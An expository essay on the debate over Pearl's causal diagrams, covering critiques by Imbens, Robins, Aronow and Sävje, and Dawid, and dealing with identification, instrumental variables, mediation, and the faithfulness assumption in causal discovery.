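The chance of a high salary is 65% with a degree (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 45% without one (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3), so a degree adds 20 percentage points. An analyst who adjusted for skill just because it was in the data would find no effect.

In potential outcomes, Z(x) is the skill somebody would have with education x, and Y(z) is the salary the person would earn with skill z. The derivation is

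P(Y(x)=y) = Σ_z P(Z(x)=z, Y(z)=y), because education affects salary only through skill

= Σ_z P(Z(x)=z) P(Y(z)=y), because Y(z) is independent of Z(x)

= Σ_z P(Z(x)=z|X=x) P(Y(z)=y|Z=z), because Z(x) is independent of X, and Y(z) of Z

= Σ_z P(z|x) P(y|z), by consistency

A two-world model fixes education at x*, keeps the distribution of skill given education and that of salary given skill, and reaches the same formula:

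q(y) = Σ_z q(z|x*) q(y|z) = Σ_z p(z|x*) p(y|z)

All three solutions are short, so the problem does not show that a graph is indispensable. Each notation does express the assumptions differently:

| Assumption | Diagram | Potential outcomes | Two-world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education affects salary only through skill | No arrow from X to Y | Y(x,z) = Y(z) | q(y\|x,z) = q(y\|z) |
| Education and skill have no common cause | No double-headed arrow between X and Z | Z(x) independent of X | q(z\|x) = p(z\|x) |
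| Salary has no common cause with education or skill | No double-headed arrow at Y | Y(z) independent of X and Z(x) | q(y\|z) = p(y\|z) |

The diagram makes it easiest to see which assumptions matter. Suppose talent raises both skill and salary but has no influence on education. The third assumption is now false, and the sum over skill gives a wrong answer. But there is still no back-door path into education, so P(y|x) remains correct. Someone using potential outcomes could reach the same conclusion by assuming directly that Y(x) is independent of X. Pearl complained that it is hard to know whether the story justifies that assumption.

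If rich parents instead help their children both to get degrees and to find well-paid jobs, the diagram gains a double-headed arrow between education and salary. It then has the front-door form, so the front-door formula gives the effect of education on salary. The two-world modeller would have to add parental wealth as an unmeasured variable and find the algebra that removes it.

The two-world model makes the assumption that mechanisms stay the same easier to see than the diagram does. Its user has to write q(y|z) = p(y|z), and may then wonder whether employers would still pay as much for skill if everybody had a degree. In the diagram, the assumption is part of the definition of do(x), so it is easy to forget.

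### Two senses of "statistical"

Most of the dispute comes from the word "statistical". Pearl limits it to the joint distribution of the observed variables, and he is right that statistics in this sense cannot answer causal questions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues are also right that statistics can answer them, because they use the word for any reasoning with a probability model, including a model of situations that nobody has observed.

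Pearl's remarks help reconcile the two positions. In his reply to Gelman's review, he counts potential outcomes as an enrichment of statistical language because they go beyond the distribution of observed variables. By that test, Y* in the aspirin model and F in Dawid's are also enrichments. Both sides also cite the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley in support. Pearl says Lindley told him that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator", while Lattimore and Rohde compare their conclusion to one that Lindley and Melvin Novick reached in 1981.

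Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that the need for assumptions does not set causal inference apart, since all inference needs them. This is true, but it matters in practice whether more data can test an assumption. If the logarithm of headache duration is not normally distributed, a larger survey will reveal it. No survey of people who choose their own doses, however large, can establish that q(y|x,z) equals p(y|x,z), because nobody in it was assigned a dose. Statisticians also make assumptions of this kind outside causal inference, for instance when they guess how people who ignored a questionnaire would have answered. But an analyst who never writes do(x) still has to decide whether that equation holds, which means asking whether anything unmeasured affects both dose and duration. Pearl asks the same question before leaving out a double-headed arrow.

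## The view that justifying the diagram is the hard part

Some critics, mostly statisticians and economists, accept Pearl's theorems but doubt that scientists can often use them. They say the hard part of a real study is showing that nothing unmeasured affects both treatment and outcome, or that one variable has no direct effect on another. Researchers can apply do-calculus only after they have done this.

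### Fisher, Cornfield and the smoking gene

Aronow and Sävje point out that scientists often disagree about the diagram itself. Drawing rival diagrams may show them exactly where they disagree, but not who is right. Their example is the 1950s argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher thought a gene might make people both more inclined to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Another statistician, Jerome Cornfield, rejected this explanation.

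If Fisher and Cornfield had each drawn a diagram, Fisher's would have had arrows from an unmeasured gene to smoking and to cancer, while Cornfield's would have had an arrow from smoking to cancer and no gene. Records of who smoked and who got cancer fit both diagrams. Drawing them would not have ended the argument, because neither man had misunderstood the other.

Later research showed that Fisher was right that some genes influence both smoking and lung cancer, but wrong about their importance. A correct diagram therefore has to include them, and do-calculus then gives no formula for the effect of smoking from records of smoking and cancer alone. Scientists still established that smoking causes cancer without measuring the genes, partly because Cornfield calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the association. They could accept his calculation without first agreeing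 on a diagram. The most important fact in this case was that the confounding was weak, which an arrow in a diagram cannot show.

### Trials as a check of procedure

A randomized trial lets scientists avoid much of this argument. People who disagree about the causes of a disease can still agree on whether a trial followed its protocol, for instance whether the allocation was random and the staff kept to it. Aronow and Sävje say a well-run trial can satisfy "even the most determined skeptic" that nothing confounds the comparison. They think Pearl misses this advantage when he treats a trial as just one more diagram without confounding.

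Their own research takes a design-based approach, which goes back to Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. It treats each patient's potential outcomes as fixed and the random allocation as the only source of chance. Suppose investigators draw lots to choose three of six patients for treatment, and the three treated patients recover while the others do not. If the treatment had no effect on anyone, the same three would have recovered whatever the draw. There are 20 equally likely ways to choose three patients from six, and only one picks those three, so the probability of this result would be 1 in 20. The calculation needs no assumptions about what causes recovery or how the six patients compare with other people.

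Because this approach assumes less, its conclusion is narrow and concerns only one intervention on six particular patients in one setting. Aronow and Sävje acknowledge that investigators who want to learn more need a model that assumes more.

Paul Rosenbaum, a statistician, made a similar case in the discussion published with Pearl's 1995 paper. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling reported that patients with advanced cancer lived longer if they took vitamin C. They had not assigned patients to treatment at random, but they believed that their treated and untreated patients were close to random samples of the same population. A randomized trial in 1985 found no benefit. According to Rosenbaum, both studies had the same diagram, with a single arrow from treatment to survival, but only the trial gave the right answer.

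Pearl replied that the diagrams differ, because the diagram for the first study must include an unmeasured common cause of treatment and survival, which makes the effect unidentifiable. This successfully defends his theorems. But Cameron and Pauling would have left out the common cause, since they believed their groups were comparable, and it took a trial to show they were wrong.

Pearl had a better answer to the demand that investigators test their assumptions. He wrote that science would make little progress if every study had to retest everything, so researchers need a way to carry the conclusions of one study into the next. For example, because the trial showed that vitamin C does not prolong survival, they can leave out the arrow from vitamin C to survival in later diagrams. This works for effects that somebody has already tested. It helps less with the assumption that nothing unmeasured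 affects both whether patients choose a treatment and how they fare, because that assumption may hold in one hospital and fail in another.

Rosenbaum's other example shows that the problem returns when investigators stop comparing the randomized groups. In a trial of the heart drug clofibrate, 15% of the patients who took the drug as instructed died within five years, against 25% of those who did not. In the placebo group, the figures were 15% and 28%, and total mortality was similar in the two randomized groups, so the gap among patients given clofibrate is not evidence that the drug worked. Patients who reliably take their pills evidently differ in other ways from those who don't.

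### Absent arrows in the fumigation diagram

Imbens makes the most detailed case against trusting a diagram, using the example that opens Pearl's 1995 paper. Farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms, which damage oats. Somebody wants to know how fumigation affects the yield, but the farmers choose which plots to treat, and their choice depends on last year's eelworms, which nobody counted. Pearl's diagram has these arrows:

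| Cause | Direct effects |
|---|---|
| Last year's eelworms (unmeasured) | Fumigation, eelworms before treatment, birds |
| Fumigation | Eelworms after treatment, yield |
| Eelworms before treatment | Eelworms after treatment |
| Eelworms after treatment | Eelworms at season's end, yield |
| Birds (unmeasured) | Eelworms at season's end |
| Eelworms at season's end | Yield |

Write X for fumigation, Y for yield, and A, B and C for the eelworm counts before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. Although two variables are unmeasured, the effect is identifiable:

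P(y|do(x)) = Σ_a,b,c P(y|x,b,c) P(b|x,a) Σ_x′ P(c|x′,a,b) P(x′,a)

As in the front-door formula, the sum over x′ averages over treated and untreated plots, which removes the influence of last year's eelworms on who fumigates.

Imbens adds an arrow from birds to yield, because birds may eat seeds, and another from fumigation to birds, because fumigation may change the birds' food supply. Either arrow makes the effect of fumigation on yield unidentifiable. With the first, investigators have no measured variable they can use to block the path fumigation ← last year's eelworms → birds → yield, and fumigation also affects yield directly. The hospital that never recorded severity had the same problem. With the second, fumigation affects the final eelworm count through the birds, while last year's eelworms affect both fumigation and the birds, so investigators cannot separate the effect on the final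 count from that confounding.

The seven variables in Pearl's diagram form 21 pairs, and arrows join only ten of them. An investigator therefore has to defend the absence of 11 arrows, as well as the assumption that no other common causes exist. Imbens says that anyone who has attended a seminar in empirical economics knows it is harder to persuade an audience that an effect is absent than to argue that one exists. He thinks the problem is worse in the social sciences than in physics, because people act deliberately and almost anything that could influence them probably does.

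Pearl wrote in the original paper that he was trying to show only what would follow from the diagram, not that the diagram was correct. When Imbens and Donald Rubin objected in 1995 that graphs hide assumptions, he replied that every unconnected pair "waves its own warning flag". The reply answers that objection well, since Imbens found his two arrows by looking at a diagram Pearl had drawn and might have missed them in a list of independences among potential outcomes. But it does not help a farmer who looks at all 11 unconnected pairs and cannot honestly defend leaving them unconnected.

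Judging which arrows belong in a diagram is especially hard when the treatment is vague. Imbens gives the example of obesity's effect on mortality. Diet might be a confounder if the intervention is surgery, but it is part of the treatment's mechanism if the intervention works by changing what people eat. Pearl answers that do(obesity) describes a "virtual intervention" in which nature sets a person's weight and leaves everything else alone. That defines the quantity within a model, but a health department could not learn from it what any available policy would achieve, which was Imbens's concern.

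### Monotonicity and the local average treatment effect

Economists often try to reduce the number of arrows they have to defend by finding an instrumental variable. This is a variable that affects who gets treated, can affect the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no unmeasured cause with the outcome. A lottery is a natural candidate.

Suppose a town draws lots for places on a job-training programme. Training is available elsewhere too, so 70% of the winners and 20% of the losers get trained. A year later, 55% of the winners and 50% of the losers have jobs. The diagram is lottery → training → job, with motivation as an unmeasured common cause of training and job. Do-calculus gives no formula for the average effect of training in this diagram.

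Write X(1) for whether a person would train after winning and X(0) for whether the same person would train after losing. There are four types of people:

| Type | After winning | After losing |
|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | Train | Train |
| Never-takers | Do not train | Do not train |
| Compliers | Train | Do not train |
| Defiers | Do not train | Train |

The lottery makes each type equally common among winners and losers. It changes nothing for always-takers or never-takers, because by assumption it affects jobs only through training. If c is the share of compliers and d the share of defiers, then

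difference in training = c − d

difference in jobs = c × (effect on compliers) − d × (effect on defiers)

Monotonicity is the assumption that X(1) ≥ X(0) for everybody, so nobody trains only because they lost. There are then no defiers, and dividing the second difference by the first gives the average effect on compliers, which is 0.05/0.50, or ten percentage points. Imbens and Joshua Angrist derived this result in 1994 and named the quantity the local average treatment effect. It is "local" because it describes the compliers, here half of the population, and not the people who would have trained or stayed away regardless.

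The monotonicity assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that 60% of the population are compliers and 10% are defiers, and that training has no effect on anyone except the defiers, whose chance of a job it lowers by 50 points. The difference in training is still 50 points, and the difference in jobs is −0.1 × −0.5, or five points. An economist who assumed monotonicity would divide the second difference by the first and report a ten-point gain, although the programme helps nobody.

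The populations with and without defiers have the same diagram. An arrow from lottery to training means that winning may change what people do, but no arrow can show that winning changes everybody's behaviour in the same direction. An investigator also cannot write the effect on compliers with the do-operator alone, because compliers are defined by what they would do under both results of the lottery, and nobody can observe both for the same person.

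Pearl's general answer is that structural models already contain potential outcomes. In 2020 he applied it to monotonicity by writing the assumption in both notations, and the two inequalities were identical. This refutes the claim that structural causal models exclude monotonicity, but it doesn't answer Imbens's narrower complaint, because the inequality has to be added to the diagram and the rules of do-calculus don't use it. *The Book of Why* concedes that instrumental variables can yield information "that goes beyond the do-calculus".

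The book calls instrumental variables a "special-purpose tool", which Aronow and Sävje find misleading because they are immensely popular in the social sciences. So are two other methods that depend on the shape of a relationship. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and below a cut-off, such as a pass mark, and assumes that nothing else changes abruptly there. Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in a treated and an untreated group, and assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. The political science blog post *Imbens on DAGs, and the Pedagogy of Causal Inference* describes the same limit in teaching. It presents diagrams as essential for teaching colliders, but reports that the diagram of an instrumental variable cannot be used to explain which effect it identifies.

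Using an instrumental variable also requires assuming that certain arrows are absent from the diagram. In a trial of a cholesterol drug, the random assignment can serve as an instrument for taking the drug. Pearl and Mackenzie appeal to common sense to rule out any effect of a random number on cholesterol except through taking the drug. Imbens suggests that side effects might lead some patients in the drug group to stop taking the drug and look for another treatment, which could also affect their cholesterol.

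### Which variables to adjust for

Imbens also argues that economists seldom need a general method for finding formulas, because they use a few standard designs for which others have already settled identification. Pearl objected in 2020 that most instruments are valid only after adjusting for other variables, and that it is difficult to tell good controls from bad ones without a graph. Pearl (2023), in *Comments on Nick Huntington-Klein's review "Pearl before economists"*, illustrates this with diagrams that differ by one arrow.

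His point applies to a well-known instrument for education, the distance from a person's childhood home to the nearest college. Suppose that growing up near a college makes people more likely to study, but also more likely to work in a city, where wages are higher. Distance then affects earnings by a second route, and adjusting for city work blocks it. Now suppose that education also leads people to work in cities. City work becomes a collider, and adjusting for it opens the path

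distance → city work ← education ← ability → earnings

The same control is now harmful. Pearl's reply answers the objection here, because an economist cannot tell which of the two cases applies just from knowing that the design is "instrumental variables".

An economist who has drawn the graph may still not know whether to adjust for a variable. Pearl's favourite example of a bad control is seat-belt use in a study of smoking and lung cancer. In his diagram, attitudes to social norms affect smoking and seat-belt use, while attitudes to health affect seat-belt use and cancer. Seat-belt use is a collider, so adjusting for it creates M-bias. Imbens finds it very implausible that attitudes to health have no effect on smoking. If they do affect smoking, they confound its relationship with cancer, and an analyst who has not measured them faces bias with or without the adjustment. Seat-belt use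 is then partly a proxy for the unmeasured confounder, and Imbens would not rule out adjusting for it. Whether to adjust depends on how strong the effects are, which the arrows do not show.

Pearl's wider defence is that rival methods for observational data also rest on untested causal assumptions. Economists who evaluate a training programme by adjusting for age, schooling and past earnings must assume ignorability, which Pearl thinks no one can judge directly. Imbens responds that economists know this assumption so well that naming it is probably enough. Pearl's argument is stronger, because familiarity makes an assumption easier to recognize but no more likely to be true. An economist who assumes ignorability is also assuming that there is no unmeasured common cause. Pearl's defence is weaker against studies that use a lottery or a trial, where the investigator knows how chance assigned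 at least one variable.

### Doubts about smoking and tar

The front-door method needs the same scrutiny, because it gets around an unmeasured confounder by assuming that several other arrows are absent. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth commented in 1995 that the confounder must have no direct effect on the intermediate variable, and that situations where researchers could confidently assume this were "likely to be exceptional".

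In Pearl's example, smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and an unmeasured gene affects smoking and cancer but not tar. The statistician David Freedman had three concerns about it, which Imbens repeats from *The Book of Why*, and Imbens adds a fourth:

| Concern | Raised by | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The gene may also affect tar deposits | Freedman | The gene confounds smoking with tar, and tar with cancer |
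| Smoking may cause cancer without tar | Freedman | The formula misses part of the effect |
| Nobody can accurately measure tar in living people | Freedman | The data for the formula do not exist |
| A hazardous workplace may cause both tar and cancer | Imbens | An unmeasured factor confounds tar with cancer |

Imbens and Rubin had raised another possibility in 1995. Smokers might be more likely to live in cities, where pollution also leaves tar in the lungs. They accused Pearl of hiding the assumption that rules this out, because he had said the only condition was that smoking has no direct effect on cancer. Pearl apologized for the terse summary and pointed out that his theorem includes the missing condition. It does, so he did not conceal the assumption, but pollution could still violate it.

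Pearl did not defend the diagram against Freedman. He wrote in the book that he had "no quarrel" with the criticism and that, because he was not a cancer specialist, he would defer to experts on whether the diagram was accurate. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it does not answer Freedman's criticism. As Imbens points out, Freedman was not a cancer specialist either, but he was willing to discuss whether the assumptions were true. Imbens argues that if nobody will defend the method's best-known example, there is little reason to expect many credible ones.

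He also compares the front-door method with instrumental variables. Both methods assume that one variable affects another only through a third. An investigator can randomize an instrument, which guarantees that nothing confounds it, but in a front-door study the investigator has no such guarantee for the link between the intermediate variable and the outcome.

Imbens regards the shortage of convincing applications as the main reason economists have not adopted diagrams. He calls the models in Pearl's books "toy models", borrowing Pearl's own phrase, and notes that economists quickly took up methods from other fields once they had seen them work on real problems. Pearl conceded that there was "much truth" in this, but blamed economists for refusing to use graphs in the first place. On his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2014), he had already compared economics with epidemiology,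 where diagrams are common. He found the two fields' problems "strikingly similar" and offered only culture as an explanation for their different use of diagrams.

The comparison weakens any argument that diagrams must be useless because economists ignore them, but the appeal to culture again doesn't address whether a diagram is justified. Prejudice among economists would not make the front-door conditions more plausible. Imbens suggests that Pearl should have worked with cancer specialists on a substantive example, and that prejudice did not prevent him from doing so.

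### Assumptions that no experiment could test

James Robins has a more technical objection. In 1995 he praised Pearl's graphical rules as "path-breaking" but warned that investigators who remove arrows must often rely on shaky beliefs. His own causal model, proposed in 1986, assumes less than Pearl's. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) compares both models and two others.

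Pearl and Robins differ on what a diagram implies about potential outcomes. Suppose a drug X may affect recovery Y both directly and by changing how well patients sleep, S. S(1) and S(0) are a patient's sleep with and without the drug, and Y(1,s) is the patient's recovery with the drug and sleep s. If the diagram has no unmeasured common causes, Pearl's model assumes that Y(1,s) is independent of both S(1) and S(0). Robins assumes only that it is independent of S(1), and both of those variables belong to a world where the patient takes the drug. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes such "single world" restrictions as possible to verify in principle. Independence between Y(1,s) and S(0) involves two worlds, and no experiment can put the same patient in both.

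For the average effect of an action, the difference is harmless. The back-door and front-door formulas and do-calculus work in Robins's model too, because each concerns one intervention at a time. It matters for mediation analysis, which tries to separate the routes by which a treatment works. An investigator might ask how much the drug would help if every patient slept as they would have slept without it. This is the natural direct effect, the average of Y(1,S(0)) minus the average of Y(0,S(0)). Pearl's extra independence gives a formula for the first term, the chance of recovery with the drug and undrugged sleep:

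Σ_s P(Y=1|X=1,s) P(s|X=0)

Two invented populations show what the assumption does. In both, half of the patients would sleep well with the drug and half would sleep well without it, and how a patient would sleep in one case is unrelated to how they would sleep in the other. The recovery rate is one half for every combination of treatment and sleep. In the first population, recovery is a coin toss. In the second, recovery without the drug is also a coin toss, but patients who take the drug recover if they sleep as they would have without it, and otherwise do not.

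Every possible trial gives the same results in the two populations, including a trial that controls both the drug and the patients' sleep. Yet if all the patients took the drug but slept as they would have without it, 50% would recover in the first population and 100% in the second. Since 50% recover without the drug in both, the natural direct effect is zero in the first population and 50 percentage points in the second. Pearl's formula gives zero for both, because his model excludes the second population by assumption. Robins's model allows both populations, so it does not identify the effect. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) states the general rule that Robins's model identifies only contrasts that experiments on the variables could in principle verify.

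Pearl's extra assumptions may be justified when somebody knows the mechanism completely. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) gives the example of logic gates in a digital circuit. The mechanisms at work in patients are rarely understood that well. Aronow and Sävje complain that *The Book of Why* gives readers a "green light" for mediation analysis without explaining the assumptions it requires.

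Imbens finds a similar assumption linking the actual and hypothetical worlds in the book's example of Alice, who has a high-school education, six years' experience and a salary of $81,000. To predict what she would have earned with a college degree, Pearl and Mackenzie estimate the difference between her salary and the one predicted from her education and experience, then add it to the salary predicted for her as a college graduate. Imbens objects that people who do unusually well in jobs for high-school graduates need not do unusually well in jobs for college graduates. Pearl and Mackenzie introduce the assumption as part of a linear model and do not point out how much their prediction depends on it.

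Pearl argues in his defence that all observational methods rest on untested assumptions. This does not answer Robins, who accepts assumptions that a particular study has not tested but rejects those that no experiment could test. The tension between the two models has led researchers to look for other ways to define direct and indirect effects. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) reviews several of these.

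## Whether data can supply or test the diagram

Causal discovery tries to infer the diagram from data, since justifying a diagram on other grounds can be hard. Observational data can rule out many diagrams and, with two further assumptions, can determine some of the arrows. But those assumptions are themselves causal, and an analyst who relies on them can go wrong even with a very large sample.

### Diagrams that no data can tell apart

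Suppose one arrow joins X and M, another joins M and Y, and there are no hidden common causes. The arrows can point in four ways:

| Diagram | X and Y overall | X and Y given M |
|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | Dependent | Independent |
| X ← M ← Y | Dependent | Independent |
| X ← M → Y | Dependent | Independent |
| X → M ← Y | Independent | Dependent |

Like the two barometer networks, the two chains and the fork fit the same distributions. Only the collider implies different independences. Diagrams that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two diagrams without hidden variables belong to the same class if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined.

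Diagrams in the same class can imply different effects. In the chain from education through skill to salary, a degree added 20 percentage points to the chance of a high salary. If skill instead comes first and affects both education and salary, the figures can be identical even though a degree adds nothing.

When arrows join every pair of variables, there are no independences to find. Three variables allow six such diagrams, all equivalent, including both diagrams of the hospital table. Huber notes that hidden variables usually enlarge the set of candidates, while outside knowledge can shrink it. For instance, earnings measured after a training course cannot have caused anyone to take it.

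### How independences can reveal an arrow

Huber also gives an example in which independences determine every arrow. The organisers of a training course toss one coin to decide who gets an invitation by e-mail and another to decide who gets one by text message. With invented figures, suppose 10% of people with no invitation take the course, 40% of those with one, and 70% of those with both. A year later, 60% of the trained and 45% of the untrained have jobs, whatever invitations they received.

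An analyst who had the records but knew nothing about the coins or the order of events would find that the e-mail and text invitations are independent overall, but not among people who were trained. In that group, 64% of those who got an e-mail also got a text, compared with 80% of those who got no e-mail. People who got an e-mail are slightly more likely to have jobs than people who didn't, but this difference disappears among people with the same training status. The same is true of texts.

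She can turn these findings into a diagram with the IC algorithm, which Thomas Verma and Pearl published in 1990:

1. Join two variables unless they are independent given some set of the others, which may be empty. This leaves e-mail–training, text–training and training–job.
2. If two unjoined variables share a neighbour, and the set that made them independent does not include that neighbour, make it a collider. This gives e-mail → training ← text.
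3. Direct the remaining links so as to avoid new colliders and cycles. An arrow from job to training would create a new collider with e-mail, so the arrow must run from training to job.

The analyst can now conclude that training raises the chance of a job by 15 percentage points. The algorithm assumes there are no hidden common causes, but here the data are also evidence against one for training and employment. People who trained without an invitation have jobs no more often than those who trained after getting one. If motivation affected both training and employment, the uninvited group would be more motivated and so would have jobs more often.

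Huber warns that most causal problems are unlikely to work out so neatly. They also require many more tests. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, each with 262,144 possible conditioning sets, or about 50 million tests. The PC algorithm saves time by searching only among neighbouring variables, and another algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes. With so many tests, some associations will appear by chance. Stricter thresholds reduce these false findings but make the algorithm miss more real effects.

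### The Markov and faithfulness assumptions

Two assumptions connect independences in the data with arrows in the diagram. One of them, the Markov assumption, is that each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. This holds in any acyclic structural causal model whose U terms are independent. It lets the analyst infer from an association that some causal connection exists, but not which one.

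Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences except those that d-separation implies. This allows the analyst to infer from an independence that an arrow is missing. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, show how it can fail. Let X be smoking, Y a measure of later disease and Z their unmeasured common causes, each with a variance of one:

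X = 0.9Z + e_X

Y = 0.72X − 0.8Z + e_Y

The covariance of smoking and disease is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8, which is zero. Smoking does a lot of harm in this model, but the association produced by the common causes exactly cancels it. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would conclude that smoking does not cause the disease.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. Coefficients a, b and c cancel only when b = −ac. The combinations that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume, so coefficients drawn from any smooth distribution have zero probability of landing on it. Robins and colleagues add that researchers already rely on faithfulness whenever they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is small.

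The defence is weaker where something regulates the outcome. A thermostat makes the furnace burn more gas on cold days and keeps the house at about the same temperature, so gas use and indoor temperature may be almost uncorrelated even though gas heats the house. Faithfulness is also a restrictive assumption. Four variables can have 18,300 patterns of conditional independence, and causal diagrams can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them.

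Other algorithms replace faithfulness with assumptions about the shape of the equations. Suppose people who sleep eight hours make about 5 mistakes on a test, and people who sleep six or ten hours make about 15, with random variation of one mistake either way. This variation is the same however long they sleep. Predicting sleep from mistakes gives an average of eight hours in both groups, but everyone with few mistakes slept eight hours while those with many slept six or ten, so the size of the error depends on the number of mistakes. Only the arrow from sleep to mistakes fits a model in which an independent error is added to the effect. This distinguishes two diagrams that no test of independence between sleep and mistakes could tell apart, but the analyst has to assume that all the unmeasured causes of the outcome amount to one independent, additive error.

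### Pearl's two positions

Pearl has made conflicting statements about whether data can reveal causes. *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (Pearl, 2013), the second chapter of his book *Causality*, presents a method he and Verma developed between 1988 and 1992 that infers some arrows from data, even if the data don't record the order of events. But in 2018 he told Igor Mandel that data alone cannot answer any causal question.

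The method uses a version of Occam's razor. If two diagrams fit the observed data, but one could fit every data set the other could, and others too, the method discards the more flexible one. In the training example, adding an arrow from e-mail to text gives a diagram that fits any possible data on e-mails, texts and training. Without that arrow, the diagram fits only data in which the two invitations are independent. The invitations are independent in the observed data, so the method keeps the simpler diagram. It accepts a causal influence only if every remaining diagram contains it.

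The two positions are compatible because the method needs causal assumptions. According to the chapter's preface, the inference works "if one makes certain assumptions about the underlying process of data generation". In the comments under his reply to Mandel, Pearl calls faithfulness "a mild causal assumption, but still causal", and says the same of assumptions about the form of the errors.

Faithfulness is also a causal assumption by Pearl's own test, because stating it requires more than the distribution of the observed variables. Zero correlation between smoking and disease is faithful to a diagram with no arrow between them and no common cause, but unfaithful to the diagram behind the equations above. The same distribution can therefore satisfy or violate the assumption, depending on what causes what.

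Faithfulness also explains why Pearl's proof to Mandel does not refute his earlier method. The proof uses a diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables, which can fit any data. If the data contain an independence, this diagram can produce it only by cancellation, so faithfulness excludes the diagram. If the data consist of only two correlated variables, they contain no independence, and the discovery algorithms give no answer either.

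### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a formal version of the motto "no causes in, no causes out". Their causal hierarchy theorem states that a higher level of question in Pearl's three-level hierarchy almost never collapses into a lower one. A level collapses into a lower one, for a given structural causal model, if every model that gives the same answers as that model at the lower level also gives the same answers at the higher level. If interventions collapsed into associations, for example, perfect observational data would determine the effect of every action.

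For models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, "almost never" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one in which any level collapses. A list of counterfactual probabilities describes everything such a model implies at the three levels. That list is a point in a finite-dimensional space, and the models in which any level collapses take up no volume in that space.

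In some models, experiments settle every counterfactual question. For example, if a fair coin determines X and Y copies X, experiments show that Y always takes the value X is given, so we also know what Y would have been if X had been different. Experiments can't settle every such question in cases like the drug trial, where half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated patients.

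The exceptions concern only counterfactuals, because associations never determine the effects of all interventions. For the hospital, Bareinboim and colleagues' construction would use a single hidden variable to fix each patient's severity, treatment and recovery, with probabilities that match the table. In this model no observed variable affects any other, so treatment has no effect, but the records look exactly the same.

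A model with a single hidden variable could also reproduce the training data, but only if its probabilities happened to make the two invitations independent. Faithfulness rules out such coincidences. The theorem covers all models that fit the data, and a causal assumption leaves an investigator with fewer to compare. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore say that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, and they mention faithfulness as an assumption that often allows researchers to discover parts of a diagram.

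### Why a large sample may not be enough

So far the analyst has known the exact distribution. With only a sample, she has to decide whether a small correlation is zero, and whether she detects a large effect may depend on that decision. If the coefficient of smoking in the smoking example is raised from 0.72 to 0.73, the correlation between smoking and disease becomes 0.01, so the model is faithful. But she would need about 40,000 people for a correlation of that size to typically be two standard errors from zero. With 5,000 people, she would probably find no significant correlation and conclude that smoking does not cause the disease. If the coefficient is 0.721, the correlation is 0.001 and she needs about four million people.

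Robins and colleagues prove that this problem has no solution under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions alone. A pointwise consistent test has a probability of error that approaches zero as the sample grows, whatever the true model is, but the sample size it needs depends on that model. With a uniformly consistent test, a single sample size keeps the probability of error below a chosen limit for every model in which the effect is either zero or larger than some stated amount. When there may be hidden confounders, pointwise consistent tests of whether X affects Y exist, but uniformly consistent ones do not. For any sample size, some faithful model with a large effect is practically indistinguishable from a model with no effect.

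The result applies to any testing method, and it also rules out valid confidence intervals that shrink to the true effect. Measuring more variables does not restore the guarantee. If the time order is unknown, the guarantee fails even without hidden confounders. In the training example, the evidence against a hidden confounder was that trained people had jobs equally often whether or not they had been invited. If the invitations had barely affected who trained, strong confounding could have left almost no difference between these two groups.

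A randomized experiment avoids the problem because it removes the arrow from the common causes to the treatment. A weak association then means a weak effect. If researchers could assign smoking at random in the example, a few dozen people would usually be enough to reveal the harm.

Two of the paper's four authors, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, had helped to develop the discovery algorithms, and the paper leaves open how to respond to the result. A Bayesian can reply that near-cancellations are improbable and matter less as the sample grows, but this works only if she also gives a reasonable prior probability to there being no hidden confounding. If that probability is tiny relative to the sample size, the data may never settle the matter.

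Another response is to assume more. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, propose stronger versions of faithfulness under which the usual algorithms, some with modifications, are uniformly consistent. These versions exclude near-cancellations as well as exact ones, for instance by assuming that no correlation the diagram allows is closer to zero than 0.05. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* (2014) instead limits how nearly effects can cancel among three variables that are all joined to one another. These assumptions restore the guarantee, but the argument that exact cancellation has zero probability does not justify them, because near-cancellations occupy a nonzero volume of the parameter space. The analyst therefore needs some reason to think that her subject contains none.

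### Dawid's warning and Gelman's objection

Philip Dawid questions inferring causes from independences, even when the independences are known exactly. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) notes that diagrams appear to let researchers draw causal conclusions from purely observational data, and argues that this needs more explicit justification than it typically gets. The people in the training records chose for themselves whether to train, so all the records come from the idle regime of the switch F in his decision-theoretic framework. The claim that training adds 15 points concerns what would happen if somebody imposed it, and none of the independences in the records covers that regime.

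*why do minimal bayes nets often correspond to causal models*, a forum post about Pearl's chapter, raises the same difficulty. Its writer accepts that minimality can fix the direction of arrows in a network of probabilities, but asks why those arrows should describe mechanisms that respond to interventions. Reading the arrows that way is a further assumption, as it is for any Bayesian network, and someone who gets the diagram from a computer program may not notice it. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, surveys what a DAG can mean and recommends diagrams that include intervention switches like F, which make the assumption visible.

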